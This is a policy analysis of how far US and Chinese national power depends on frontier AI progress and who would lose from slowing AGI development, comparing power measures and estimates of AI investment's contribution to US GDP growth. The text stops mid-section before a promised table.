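# How far national power depends on AI progress, and which countries would bear the cost of slowing AGI development

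## What it means for a country to depend on AI progress

A country depends on AI progress to the extent that slower progress would leave it in a weaker position. A few countries have companies that build the most capable AI systems, while others make the chips, host the data centers, or buy access to systems built abroad. Slowing progress would therefore weaken some countries more than others. Analysts disagree about which would lose the most, partly because they use terms such as "power", "dependence" and "slowing" to mean different things.

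### Basic terms

National power is a state's capacity to get what it wants from other states. Nobody can observe that capacity directly, so analysts estimate it from resources. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper that models how AI contributes to strategic competition, defines power as the resources themselves, which include any diplomatic, informational, military or economic means a nation can use to pursue its goals. But a state can have ample resources and still fail to get what it wants from others, and much of the argument about AI concerns how states turn resources into influence.

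Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. A model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to write, reason, code or carry out tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a think-tank study of the US-China rivalry, defines it in nearly the same way, as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. There is no agreed test for AGI or superintelligence, and a government that wanted to slow AGI would in practice have to slow frontier AI.

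Compute is the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run models. Anthropic, a leading US laboratory, calls it the most important ingredient for frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, attributes roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model to specialized chips, and another quarter to half to research staff. It also estimates that better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 125 in two years, so a country that cannot buy enough chips to lead may still be able to buy enough to reach the same performance later.

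A slowdown is any policy that delays frontier AI progress. A pause is a slowdown in which progress stops for a time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for slower gains in capability but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and still argued for slowing down. An estimate of the cost of a full stop is therefore a poor guide to the cost of what Amodei proposes.

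Adoption, the spread of existing AI through a country's firms, government and households, can continue even if frontier AI stops advancing. During a pause, for example, a hospital could still install a model released the year before.

### Dependence and exposure

A country's dependence on AI progress is its position at some later date if frontier AI keeps advancing, minus its position at the same date if frontier AI advances more slowly. At most one of those futures will happen, so dependence has to be estimated. Exposure, the part of a country's present output, wealth or exports that comes from AI, is easier to determine because it can in principle be measured today.

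A country can be highly exposed to AI without depending much on AI progress. Suppose it earns a tenth of its income from AI chips and would sell every chip it makes even if models stopped improving, because customers still need chips to run existing models. Its exposure is large, but its dependence is small, at least for some years. A country with hardly any AI industry might still be highly dependent if its workforce is shrinking and it is counting, knowingly or not, on future models to do work that it will have nobody to do.

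CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a November 2025 estimate by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese. China still had more users, about 150 million compared with 58 million in the United States. These figures show how widely people were using AI, but not what they would lose if the next model came a year late, since many of them may not be using the latest model to begin with.

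The same reasoning applies to the gap between rivals. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, posted on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that anyone considering a slowdown should ask how large the gap between the United States and China would be if American companies slowed. They distinguish Chinese capability that comes from domestic compute, talent and data from capability that derives from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Today's gap is compatible with either a large or a small American share. If the share is large, a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well, because there would be less to copy, but if it is small, China would keep its own pace and close the gap.

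Because dependence is defined as a comparison, the answer varies with the date. A year's delay might leave a country visibly poorer in 2030 but make almost no difference by 2045, unless a rival used the year to take something the country could not win back. Dependence can also be negative. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China, and they include large-scale misalignment or loss of control as well as economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, and downstream political effects. If fast progress carries a serious chance of a disaster that slower progress would avert, a country may be better off in the slower future, and an estimate that counts only the forgone growth will overstate what it gives up.

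### Three kinds of loss

A slowdown in AI progress can leave a country poorer than it would have been, weaker relative to a rival, or with less leverage over others. A country can suffer any of these losses without the rest, though people often treat them as one.

Suppose that if AI progress continues, country A will produce 110 and country B 100 in some future year, so A's output will be 1.10 times B's. A slowdown that cuts A's output to 105 and B's to 98 would leave both poorer and reduce that ratio to 1.07. The table adds two other slowdowns that reduce A's output by the same amount.

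| Future | Output of A | Output of B | A's output divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress continues | 110 | 100 | 1.10 |
| Slowdown that costs B a little | 105 | 98 | 1.07 |
| Slowdown that costs B nothing | 105 | 100 | 1.05 |
| Slowdown that costs B more than A | 105 | 94 | 1.12 |

A loses 5 in all three cases, or about 4.5 percent of its output. Its lead over B shrinks if B loses a smaller percentage and grows if B loses a larger one. The break-even point is a fall in B's output to about 95.5. Even a good estimate of what a slowdown would cost the American economy is therefore not enough to determine whether the United States would lose ground to China. That also requires an estimate of the cost to China, and such estimates are much scarcer.

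Whether a government should care more about the 5 or the ratio is partly a question of values. Households in A feel the loss of income, whatever happens in B. A defense ministry planning for war with B will look at the ratio, and might gladly accept the outcome in the last row of the table.

The table omits leverage, which a state has when it controls something others need and can harm them by withholding it. For example, a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses when Chinese companies seek access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centers outside China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months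 to a year or longer if it loses that access entirely. This is only the company's forecast, but it suggests that Washington may be able to double a foreign firm's development time by changing a licensing rule.

A slowdown could weaken the leverage the United States gets from chip controls without reducing American output. The controls hold other countries back most when the frontier is advancing and each new model needs more compute than the last. If the frontier stopped advancing while better algorithms kept halving the compute needed to reach it, the restricted chips would matter less each year to countries that are behind. A slowdown might instead strengthen that leverage if it came with stricter controls that both sides had agreed to enforce.

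### The position in December 2026

US companies have the strongest models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places in the ranking that accompanied Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). China's models come closest, and many of the best are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones depend on what is compared. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. Epoch AI also estimates that open-weight models from any country have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek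 V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. These figures are compatible, but they support only a rough estimate of some months.

The gap may now be growing. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the leading model 58 points on a new version of its index and the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46. It reported that the gap had widened from 3 points to 12. The new version relies much more on private test questions, so some of the change probably reflects harder tests rather than a sudden American advance. Another Chinese laboratory, Z.AI, has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, which is better evidence of a real change. One of The Business Times' sources blames the delay partly on American companies' improved defenses against distillation.

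The leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories have endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

### Two claims about who would lose

One common view, the concentrated-bet view, is that the United States has staked its position on AI and so would lose most from a slowdown. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, has a section titled "National Power Depends on Winning the AI Race". In an essay for CFIR, a Greek foreign-policy council, Ariel Levite and Athanasios Platias are far less happy about the bet but agree that America has made it, while China has spread its investment over many technologies.

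The opposing view is that power rests on wider foundations, such as industry, energy, armed forces and institutions, so a slowdown in frontier AI would change little. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that power comes from the ability to deploy AI across the everyday economy and earn public trust, and suggests that China may already be years ahead in this. CNAS holds that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would still have to find valuable tasks for it and do them at a reasonable cost. Levite and Platias argue that AI may help to design a better submarine, but a country would still have to build the shipyard, which can take decades.

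The same two authors can consistently support both views because a country can concentrate its investment on a technology that turns out to matter less than it hoped. In that case, a slowdown would hurt its investors considerably but reduce its power only a little. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, raises the related possibility that American frontier models are already losing ground to cheaper open ones, even without a slowdown.

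Each view also depends on a further premise. If power depends on being ahead in AI, a slowdown that held the United States and China back equally would lose the United States money but not its lead. The concentrated-bet view therefore also depends on China slowing less, or being able to do more with what it already has. The wide-foundations view depends on countries being able to get most of the benefit from models that already exist. This might be true of an office assistant but false of a system that designs drugs or finds flaws in an enemy's software, where a slightly better model may succeed at something the previous one could not do at all. The Stimson Center's picture of Chinese deployment is also hard to reconcile with the Microsoft estimate of users, although a count of users would miss AI that runs a port or a power grid.

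Testing the two claims requires a measure of power and an estimate of how much of each country's economic and military strength depends on AI now, and how much would depend on it later. It also requires specifying the slowdown and comparing the losses when one country slows alone with the losses when both leaders slow, before turning to the countries that supply, host or only use AI. Those losses determine what terms the United States and China might accept, and whether they would keep them.

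## Choosing a measure of national power and weighing AI against its other sources

The United States leads China on some numerical measures of national power and trails on others. The measures also differ in how much weight they give AI. One common measure hardly reflects it, while another magnifies any growth it brings. Estimates of how much a country would lose from a slowdown can therefore depend heavily on the measure chosen.

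### Three measures

According to a codebook from the University of Denver's Korbel School, the two measures of national power that researchers use most are gross domestic product (GDP) and the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC).

GDP is the market value of everything a country produces in a year. Economists compare it across countries either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which corrects for prices and wages being lower in some countries than in others. In World Bank figures for 2024, the United States produced about $29 trillion and China about $19 trillion at market rates, but at purchasing power parity China's output was about $38 trillion. The market-rate figure is the better guide to how much imported oil or machinery China can buy, because it pays world prices for them. But that figure understates how many welders and sailors China can employ, since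 it pays them Chinese wages.

GDP counts AI at the price customers pay, which can be a poor measure of how much it helps them. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, reports that Chinese models released early in 2026 performed within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. If two households buy the same help at those prices, one from an American model and the other from a Chinese one, the first purchase adds about ten times as much to GDP. A model that someone downloads free and runs at home adds little beyond the cost of the electricity.

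CINC ignores prices. It comes from Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set that covers 1816 to 2022 and records six things for each state: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A state's score is the average of its six shares of the world total. A state with 10 percent of the world's iron and steel production and 4 percent of each of the other five would score 0.05. The United States in 1945 has the highest score on record, according to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a software guide to the data.

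By 2012 China was well ahead on this index, with about 0.22 to America's 0.14. The United States leads on only one of the six components, military spending. China makes more than half of the world's steel and the United States about 4 percent, and the index gives steel production the same weight as military spending. The index is also sensitive to data errors. The project found a typing error in its figure for Russian troops in 2000, and correcting it cut Russia's score for that year from 0.11 to 0.05.

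AI affects CINC mainly through the energy that data centers use. If new data centers raised a country's share of world energy consumption by one percentage point, its score would rise by a sixth of a point, whether they ran AI or mined cryptocurrency. CINC would therefore show almost no loss of power from a slowdown in AI, even if the real loss were large.

Both measures add up what a country has without subtracting what it must spend to keep itself going. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley called such gross measures misleading and proposed subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets. In his example, the Opium Wars of the nineteenth century, China lost to Britain even though its GDP and defense budget were more than twice Britain's and it had an army of 800,000 against the 7,000 troops that Britain sent. China had much higher costs of production,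 welfare and security, which left it fewer resources for the fight.

Nobody keeps full accounts of such costs for every country, so Beckley uses GDP multiplied by GDP per head as a proxy. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* traces the idea to the economic historian Paul Bairoch, who thought that a nation's strength lay in some combination of the two. A country with a large GDP and a low GDP per head has many people to support and little to spare. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* explains that Beckley's book on the same subject also uses GDP per head as a proxy for military efficiency.

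The table below compares the two countries on each measure. The GDP rows use the rounded World Bank figures for 2024, with populations of 340 million and 1.41 billion. The CINC scores are for 2012.

| Measure | United States | China | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates | $29 trillion | $19 trillion | United States, 1.5 times |
| GDP at purchasing power parity | $29 trillion | $38 trillion | China, 1.3 times |
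| CINC | 0.14 | 0.22 | China, 1.6 times |
| GDP × GDP per head, market rates | 9.7 | 1 | United States, about 10 times |
| GDP × GDP per head, purchasing power parity | 2.4 | 1 | United States, 2.4 times |

Depending on the measure, the United States has less than two-thirds of China's power or about ten times China's. A claim that one country "is ahead" therefore means little without a stated measure.

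### How the measure changes the cost of a slowdown

Beckley's index multiplies GDP by GDP per head, which equals GDP squared divided by population. If a slowdown cut a country's GDP by 5 percent and left its population unchanged, its score on the index would fall by almost 10 percent. The index also magnifies changes between rivals. In the earlier example, a slowdown left country B's output unchanged but cut country A's from 1.10 times B's to 1.05 times. If their populations are equal, A's lead on Beckley's index falls from 21 percent to about 10 percent. Two analysts who agreed about every economic effect of the slowdown could therefore report different losses in A's lead, 5 percentage points using GDP or about 11 using Beckley's index.

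The larger number is partly justified. If AI lets the same population produce more, the country has no extra people to feed, so more of the added output is available for other purposes. But AI also requires upkeep, because the chips in a data center lose most of their value within a few years. GDP does not subtract this loss. A country that spends heavily on chips raises its GDP by the full value of what it builds at home, then has to spend again to maintain the same capacity. Beckley found that older comparisons counted gross size without subtracting upkeep. Using his own formula can lead to the same error when much of a country's growth comes from short-lived equipment.

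Another common error is to count AI twice by scoring a country on GDP, scoring it separately on AI, and adding the two. GDP already includes what customers pay for models and what companies spend on data centers, less the equipment they import. Including share prices can count AI a third time, because they reflect the future profits investors expect from it. A cleaner method is to choose one measure and estimate it with and without the slowdown, so that AI counts only through its effect on that measure. Abilities that have no market price, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software, need to be assessed separately rather than added as points to an economic index.

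Each of these measures also counts resources that a state may not control. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that the ability to develop new models and the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses are found mainly in private laboratories. Washington would have to persuade, pay or compel a company before it could use either. Steel mills are also outside the government's direct control, but it can buy steel from many suppliers, while only a handful of firms build frontier models.

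### The two countries apart from AI

An index also doesn't show what a country's power consists of, and a slowdown would affect some parts far more than others. The next table compares the United States and China on resources other than AI. Its figures come from CSIS, the Stimson Center, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the UN trade body UNCTAD, the Swedish arms-tracking institute SIPRI, and *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, a column by Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations.

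| Resource | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing output, 2024 | about 17% | about 28% | World Bank |
| Manufacturing workers | 13 million | 105 million | Stimson Center |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 393,700 | 2,027,200 | CSIS |
| Factory robots installed in 2024 | about 34,000 | about 295,000 | Froman |
| Electricity demand added in 2024 | about 130 TWh | about 600 TWh | Stimson Center |
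| Share of world merchant shipbuilding, 2024 | under 1% | more than half | UNCTAD |
| Population, 2024 | 340 million | 1.41 billion | World Bank |
| Share of world currency reserves, end of 2024 | about 58% in dollars | about 2% in renminbi | IMF |
| Nuclear warheads in military stockpiles, January 2025 | about 3,700 | about 600 | SIPRI |

China leads in most of what a country needs to make physical goods, and overwhelmingly in shipbuilding. In a long war, the side that can replace lost ships and missiles has an advantage that no AI model can quickly supply. China also generated more electricity in 2024 than the United States, the European Union and India combined, according to the Stimson Center.

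However, Beckley's warning about gross size applies to factories. China has about eight times as many manufacturing workers as the United States but produces only about 1.6 times as much, so an American worker produces roughly five times as much by value. Dividing the robots in the table by the number of manufacturing workers gives about 19 robots per thousand workers in China and 30 in the United States. Yet the Stimson Center also reports that China has overtaken Germany and Japan in robot density, which can only be right if the calculation used a much lower count of Chinese workers. China clearly has more robots and is adding them much faster, but whether its factories are more automated than American ones depends on who is counted as a factory worker.

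Some of these resources feed into AI. In October 2026, Eric Schmidt, Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the strengths and weaknesses of the United States and China mirror each other. According to Huxiu's Chinese summary of the essay, *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), the United States has the best chips and models but an aging grid, while China has ample electricity and strong manufacturing but lacks the most advanced chips. China's electricity is therefore worth less to its AI companies than it would be if they had all the chips they wanted, but it still powers steel mills and car plants regardless of what happens to frontier AI.

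China also gets leverage from minerals. According to Froman, Beijing announced rules in October 2025 claiming jurisdiction over any product containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese heavy rare earths. China suspended them the next month as part of a trade truce. A government that can trade such controls for concessions has a fairly direct form of power, which neither GDP nor CINC measures.

The United States leads in finance, alliances and nuclear weapons. Other governments hold most of their reserves in dollars, which makes it cheaper for Washington to borrow and lets it shut foreign banks out of much of the world's payments. The United States has defense commitments to 31 other members of NATO and to countries in Asia and the Pacific, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. The United States and these allies produce more than half of world GDP at market exchange rates. China has one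 formal defense treaty, with North Korea. Adding allies to the American side would reverse the purchasing-power comparison in the first table, but the combined total matters only to the extent that they would act together in a crisis.

America's six-to-one lead in nuclear warheads matters less than the ratio suggests, since a few hundred warheads that survive an attack are enough to devastate any country. Slowing AI would not reduce either side's arsenal.

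Maintaining American power is also expensive. According to Huxiu, the US government spent about $881 billion on interest in 2024, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defense. Schmidt, Ferguson and Klaassen think that a great power can manage at most two of three things at once: a technological lead, worldwide commitments and generous welfare. GDP per head does not capture this burden, so Beckley's index probably overstates American power somewhat.

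Part of America's financial strength also depends on AI. CSIS calculates that in January 2026 Tesla alone had a market value of $1.46 trillion, more than Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi combined. Such valuations are based partly on hopes for AI, so a slowdown could reduce them. The dollar's place in world reserves is much older than the AI boom and would probably survive the end of it.

### What the technology tracker counts

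Many accounts of Chinese strength cite the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank whose Critical Technology Tracker ranks countries in fields from batteries to quantum sensors. Graylin reports that China leads in 66 of the tracker's 74 technologies and lists this lead among the foundations for deploying AI at scale.

ASPI's tracker measures each country's share of the most-cited 10 percent of research papers on each technology. It does not count factories, products, sales or weapons. ASPI collects this data because highly cited papers may well be an early sign of where an industry will be strong in ten years, but a country can lead in papers long before it can make the technology they describe.

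Chips show the problem with treating a research lead as power. In its 2024 update, ASPI ranked China first in research on chip design and fabrication. Yet the Stimson Center calls semiconductors China's principal constraint, and Graylin, who is generally skeptical of American export controls, puts Chinese chips one or two generations behind the best. Judged by research alone, China would seem strongest in the technology where it depends most on others.

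The tracker probably understates the American position in AI itself. As Graylin observes, Chinese laboratories usually publish detailed technical papers with their major models. The leading American companies keep much of their best work secret, so other researchers cannot cite it.

### The argument that America has made one bet

Levite and Platias, in their August 2026 essay for CFIR, begin by comparing the United States to an investor who buys one stock and China to an investor who buys many. They argue that the United States has put most of its new investment into AI because it believes leadership there will bring prosperity, military superiority and political influence. China has invested in AI too, but also in robotics, batteries, shipbuilding, aerospace, energy, biotechnology and several other fields. Nobody knows which of these will matter most. A concentrated investor earns more if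 the central assumption is right, but loses far more if it is wrong.

They add that turning a lead in software into power requires physical industries that take decades to build, which gives a rival time to respond. In their account, the United States won the Cold War because its economy and institutions kept producing new advantages after old ones had faded, not because of any single breakthrough.

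Levite and Platias credit the phrase "cosmic bet" to Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist. It probably comes from his August 5, 2026 essay in *Foreign Policy*, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *哈佛大学教授：美国正在豪赌AI，但要是赌输了怎么办？* (2026). Allison attributes the bet to companies pursuing fortunes in the trillions, economic officials who hope AI will raise productivity enough to rescue the public finances, and security strategists who believe the first country to reach AGI will gain an irreversible advantage.

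Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, which discusses Dan Wang's book *Breakneck*, raised this worry before either essay. It warned that America could be in real trouble if AGI disappointed after the government had also suppressed renewable energy.

Allison contends that China could have made the same bet and chose not to. It has sovereign wealth funds of $3.6 trillion and ran a trade surplus of $1.2 trillion last year, yet in 2025 Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent together spent only about a tenth as much on AI as the big American technology companies. But if the Chinese companies could not buy enough advanced chips, they may have held back more from necessity than from prudence. The evidence is mixed. Graylin notes that Beijing requires companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chips, even though Washington now allows the sale. The motive hardly matters to the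 effect of a slowdown, because a country that has spread its investments depends less on AI whether or not it had a choice.

Allison also relies on the performance of Chinese models in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared to match the best American systems at far lower cost. That part of the case looked weaker by October, when Artificial Analysis's new index had the best open-weight model 12 points behind the leader.

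The most useful objection to Levite and Platias comes from a CSIS assessment published before they wrote. CSIS argues that both strategies are incomplete and that each country relies on the other. Chinese companies raise money in American markets, where 286 of them are listed. American companies use cheap Chinese models, as Airbnb does for customer service. If the two economies separated, China would lose capital and some computing infrastructure, and American firms would lose a low-cost supplier.

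The comparison with an investment portfolio is also weak because diversification protects an investor only if the holdings do not all fall together, and China's favored industries share the same sources of subsidy and many of the same export markets. A fall in foreign demand for Chinese goods could hurt batteries, cars and robots at once. CSIS reports that profits in electric vehicles fell by 33 percent between 2017 and 2024 as subsidized firms competed, and that 34 percent of supported industries kept their support for only a year. Levite and Platias acknowledge the danger of overcapacity and misallocation. They also argue that China benefits from links among its industries, but those links can also spread failure from one industry to another.

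America's bet may also be less risky than it looks. Dean Ball argues in an essay that America and China have each settled on the strategy that suits them, with advanced AI software drawing on American strengths in chips, cloud computing and finance, and robots drawing on Chinese strengths in mass manufacturing. Google, Microsoft and Amazon alone have more than half of the global cloud market, according to CSIS. It is sensible for a country to specialize in what it does best, but demand for it may still fall short.

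More importantly, Levite and Platias compare where the two countries are putting new money and leave out what they already have. New American investment is heavily concentrated in AI, but existing American power is much less so, because the dollar, the alliances and the nuclear arsenal would all survive a bad decade for AI companies. Their argument is therefore stronger as a warning about the 2040s, when today's investments will have become factories and power plants, than as a description of how vulnerable the United States is now.

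A slowdown would not necessarily lose the bet, either. Levite, Platias and Allison mostly worry about what happens if AI fails to deliver what its backers expect. A deliberate slowdown would delay AI's gains without making the technology less promising. Companies that borrowed to build data centers would still owe interest during the delay, so the damage would depend on how long it lasted and how much they could earn from their existing models.

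## Measuring how much of today's economy rests on AI investment

Estimates of how much recent American growth came from AI range from almost nothing to more than 90 percent. Analysts mostly agree on how much companies spent, but they disagree on whether to subtract imported equipment, add spending by households whose shares have risen, or account for what else the economy would have produced if nobody had built the data centers.

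Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts investment in data centers and the computers and communications equipment that fill them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of US GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that planned projects would require an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's canal, railroad or highway booms took.

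### From spending to GDP

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. If Microsoft buys $4 million of servers from a factory in Mexico, American investment and imports both rise by $4 million, so GDP doesn't change. Subtracting imports removes goods that were counted as investment but made abroad. It doesn't mean that the purchase harmed the economy. The wages of the electricians who wire the data center still count toward GDP because their work is done in the United States.

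AI also affects GDP through share prices, because people whose shares have risen tend to spend some of the gain. Economists call this the wealth effect and usually measure it as the number of extra cents people spend each year for every extra dollar of wealth.

Suppose a country's GDP grows from 1,000 to 1,020 in a year when AI investment rises by 12. Three-quarters of the new equipment comes from abroad. Optimism about AI also raises the value of households' shares by 100, and households spend 3 cents of each dollar of that gain.

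| Step | AI's contribution | Share of the growth of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the whole rise in AI investment | 12 | 60% |
| Subtract 9 of imported equipment | 3 | 15% |
| Add 3 of spending from share gains | 6 | 30% |
| Assume other activity would have replaced half | 3 | 15% |

The last row has to be estimated with a model, because national accounts record only what happened. Without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and some of the workers and money that went into data centers would have gone into houses or factories.

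### The published estimates

The best-known large figure also comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. He calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of its growth (Fortune, 2025). Without them, growth would have been 0.1 percent, a number CSIS repeats in its account of the risks in America's AI strategy.

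That calculation does not subtract imports, and it divides by unusually low GDP growth. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at 3.8 percent in the second, an average of about 1.6 percent. If the economy had been growing at 3.5 percent, the same investment would have accounted for about 40 percent of growth. Furman himself said that the economy probably would still have grown without AI, because cheaper credit and power might have let other sectors make up about half of the lost growth.

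In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that subtracting imports reduced technology investment's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. Over the first nine months of the year, net technology investment accounted for an average of about 20 percent of growth, and consumer spending contributed more in each quarter. The investment research firm Evercore ISI, whose work the paper cites, estimated a similar share for the first half of the year, but about 70 percent with imports included.

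Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen use a related method in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026). Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their estimate of AI's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2026 as 0.73 percentage points out of 2.1 percent, or 35 percent of growth. That estimate subtracts 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. Without the subtraction, the share would be 56 percent. Data revisions also affect the share. Economist Menzie Chinn's Econbrowser post *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* gives the same team's estimate as 0.63 points out of 1.6 percent, or 39 percent.

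Other estimates fall on either side. *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, from the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment contributed 1.3 percentage points of the roughly 2 percent cumulative growth over three recent quarters. *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026), from France's statistics office, INSEE, attributes a third of American growth in 2025 to digital investment. At the low end, Goldman Sachs puts the contribution for 2025 at about zero after accounting for imports, according to a secondhand comparison of estimates by Peerlabs (2026).

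| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | AI's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman's 2025 calculation, in Fortune | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
| Evercore ISI, in Carpinelli and colleagues | First half of 2025 | No | about 70% |
| Apollo | Three recent quarters | Probably not | about 65% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | about 35% |
| INSEE | 2025 | No | about 33% |
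| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Yes | about 20% |
| Goldman Sachs, in Peerlabs | 2025 | Yes | about 0% |

None of these figures isolates AI, because American national accounts have no line for it. "Software" includes payroll programs, and "computers" includes ordinary office machines. Company accounts also mix AI with other spending. Amazon spends more on buildings and equipment than any other technology company, but servers and networking gear made up only about a third of the buildings and equipment it owned at the end of 2025.

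The net investment figures can also understate exposure. A data center adds to GDP when a company builds it and again when customers pay to use it, but investment figures include only the first. Carpinelli and colleagues measured output by industry and found that technology sectors supplied about 40 percent of growth in the first half of 2025, though this broader measure includes much that has nothing to do with AI. Official statistics, however, may miss part of what American chip designers earn on hardware that foreign factories make for them.

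### Furman's simulation of an economy without the boom

In November 2026 Furman asked instead how large the economy would be if the data center boom had never happened. He used FRB/US, the model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. It has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets.

Furman first adjusted every equation so that the model reproduced history exactly. He then changed one input, the amount by which spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment exceeded its 2015–2022 trend, and solved the model again. That extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75 percent of it went to imports, based on import shares of about 90 percent for computers and 10 percent for construction. In the simulation, the Fed raises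 interest rates as demand and inflation rise, which holds back housing and other activity that depends on borrowing.

The buildout alone raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage point. Imports account for most of the drop from 1.3 to 0.3, since a quarter of 1.3 is close to 0.3. Furman then added the rise in AI share prices, which he treated as reflecting investors' expectations of higher company earnings. The combined effect was about 0.6 percent on GDP and 0.3 points on unemployment, so by this estimate higher share prices have raised American output about as much as the buildout has.

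These percentages measure the effect on the level of GDP after more than two years of building, while the accounting estimates measure contributions to growth in particular quarters. Spread over nine quarters, a 0.3 percent gain adds a little over 0.1 percentage point a year to growth. Even with share prices included, AI demand accounts for far less of the expansion than the 2025 headlines suggested.

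If the boom and the share gains both disappeared, the modeled effects would roughly reverse, but faster. Growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second, well short of a recession. The effect on relative power would also be slight. In 2024 figures at market exchange rates, a 0.6 percent cut in American GDP would lower it from 1.53 to about 1.52 times China's.

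There are good reasons to think this estimate is low. Furman cautions in *What If?* that FRB/US tends to produce small responses, partly because its builders estimated it from calm periods, and that it handles the financial system poorly. A crash does much of its damage through banks, lenders and frightened employers. The simulation also leaves out any productivity gains from AI, which he thinks are beginning to appear but are still small. The boom is also still under way. If extra spending kept growing by half a percent of GDP a year, the buildout alone would raise GDP by about 0.7 percent by the end of 2028, so a later reversal would do more damage.

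### Share prices and household spending

The effect of share prices is the least certain part of the sum. In *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, a Banque de France analysis, Bigot and Espic (2026) estimate that rising household wealth produced about half of American consumption growth in 2025. Consumption grew by 2.1 percent and makes up nearly 70 percent of GDP, so their result implies a boost to GDP of about 0.7 percent. INSEE puts the boost at 0.1 percent, although both teams fitted the same general type of model to data from 1990 to 2019. Neither estimate separates AI shares from the rest of the market.

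The smaller figure may be closer for AI, partly because gains in AI stocks go mostly to people who could already afford what they wanted. *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, a Federal Reserve note by Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), found that since 2012 Americans have spent about 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of wealth of all kinds. The figure was only 0.8 cents for the top fifth of households by income, compared with 7.5 cents for everyone else. For share wealth, it was slightly above 1 cent.

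In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), Chinn applies the 2.7-cent figure, which he credits to Bigot and Espic, to shares. He supposes that American shares lose about $3 trillion in value and do not recover by the end of the year. At 2.7 cents per dollar lost, households would spend about $81 billion less, or 0.3 percent of consumption. Because consumption had been growing at 2.5 percent, he concludes that the fall would not by itself turn GDP growth negative. He adds that a disorderly adjustment could raise uncertainty and depress demand further.

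The conclusion depends on the size of the fall in wealth as well as on how many cents households cut from their spending for each dollar they lose. The next table repeats the calculation for a $12 trillion loss, about as much as American households gained in financial wealth in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to INSEE. The highest rate comes from Moody's, as cited by Northern Trust. The percentages assume annual consumption of about $23.5 trillion.

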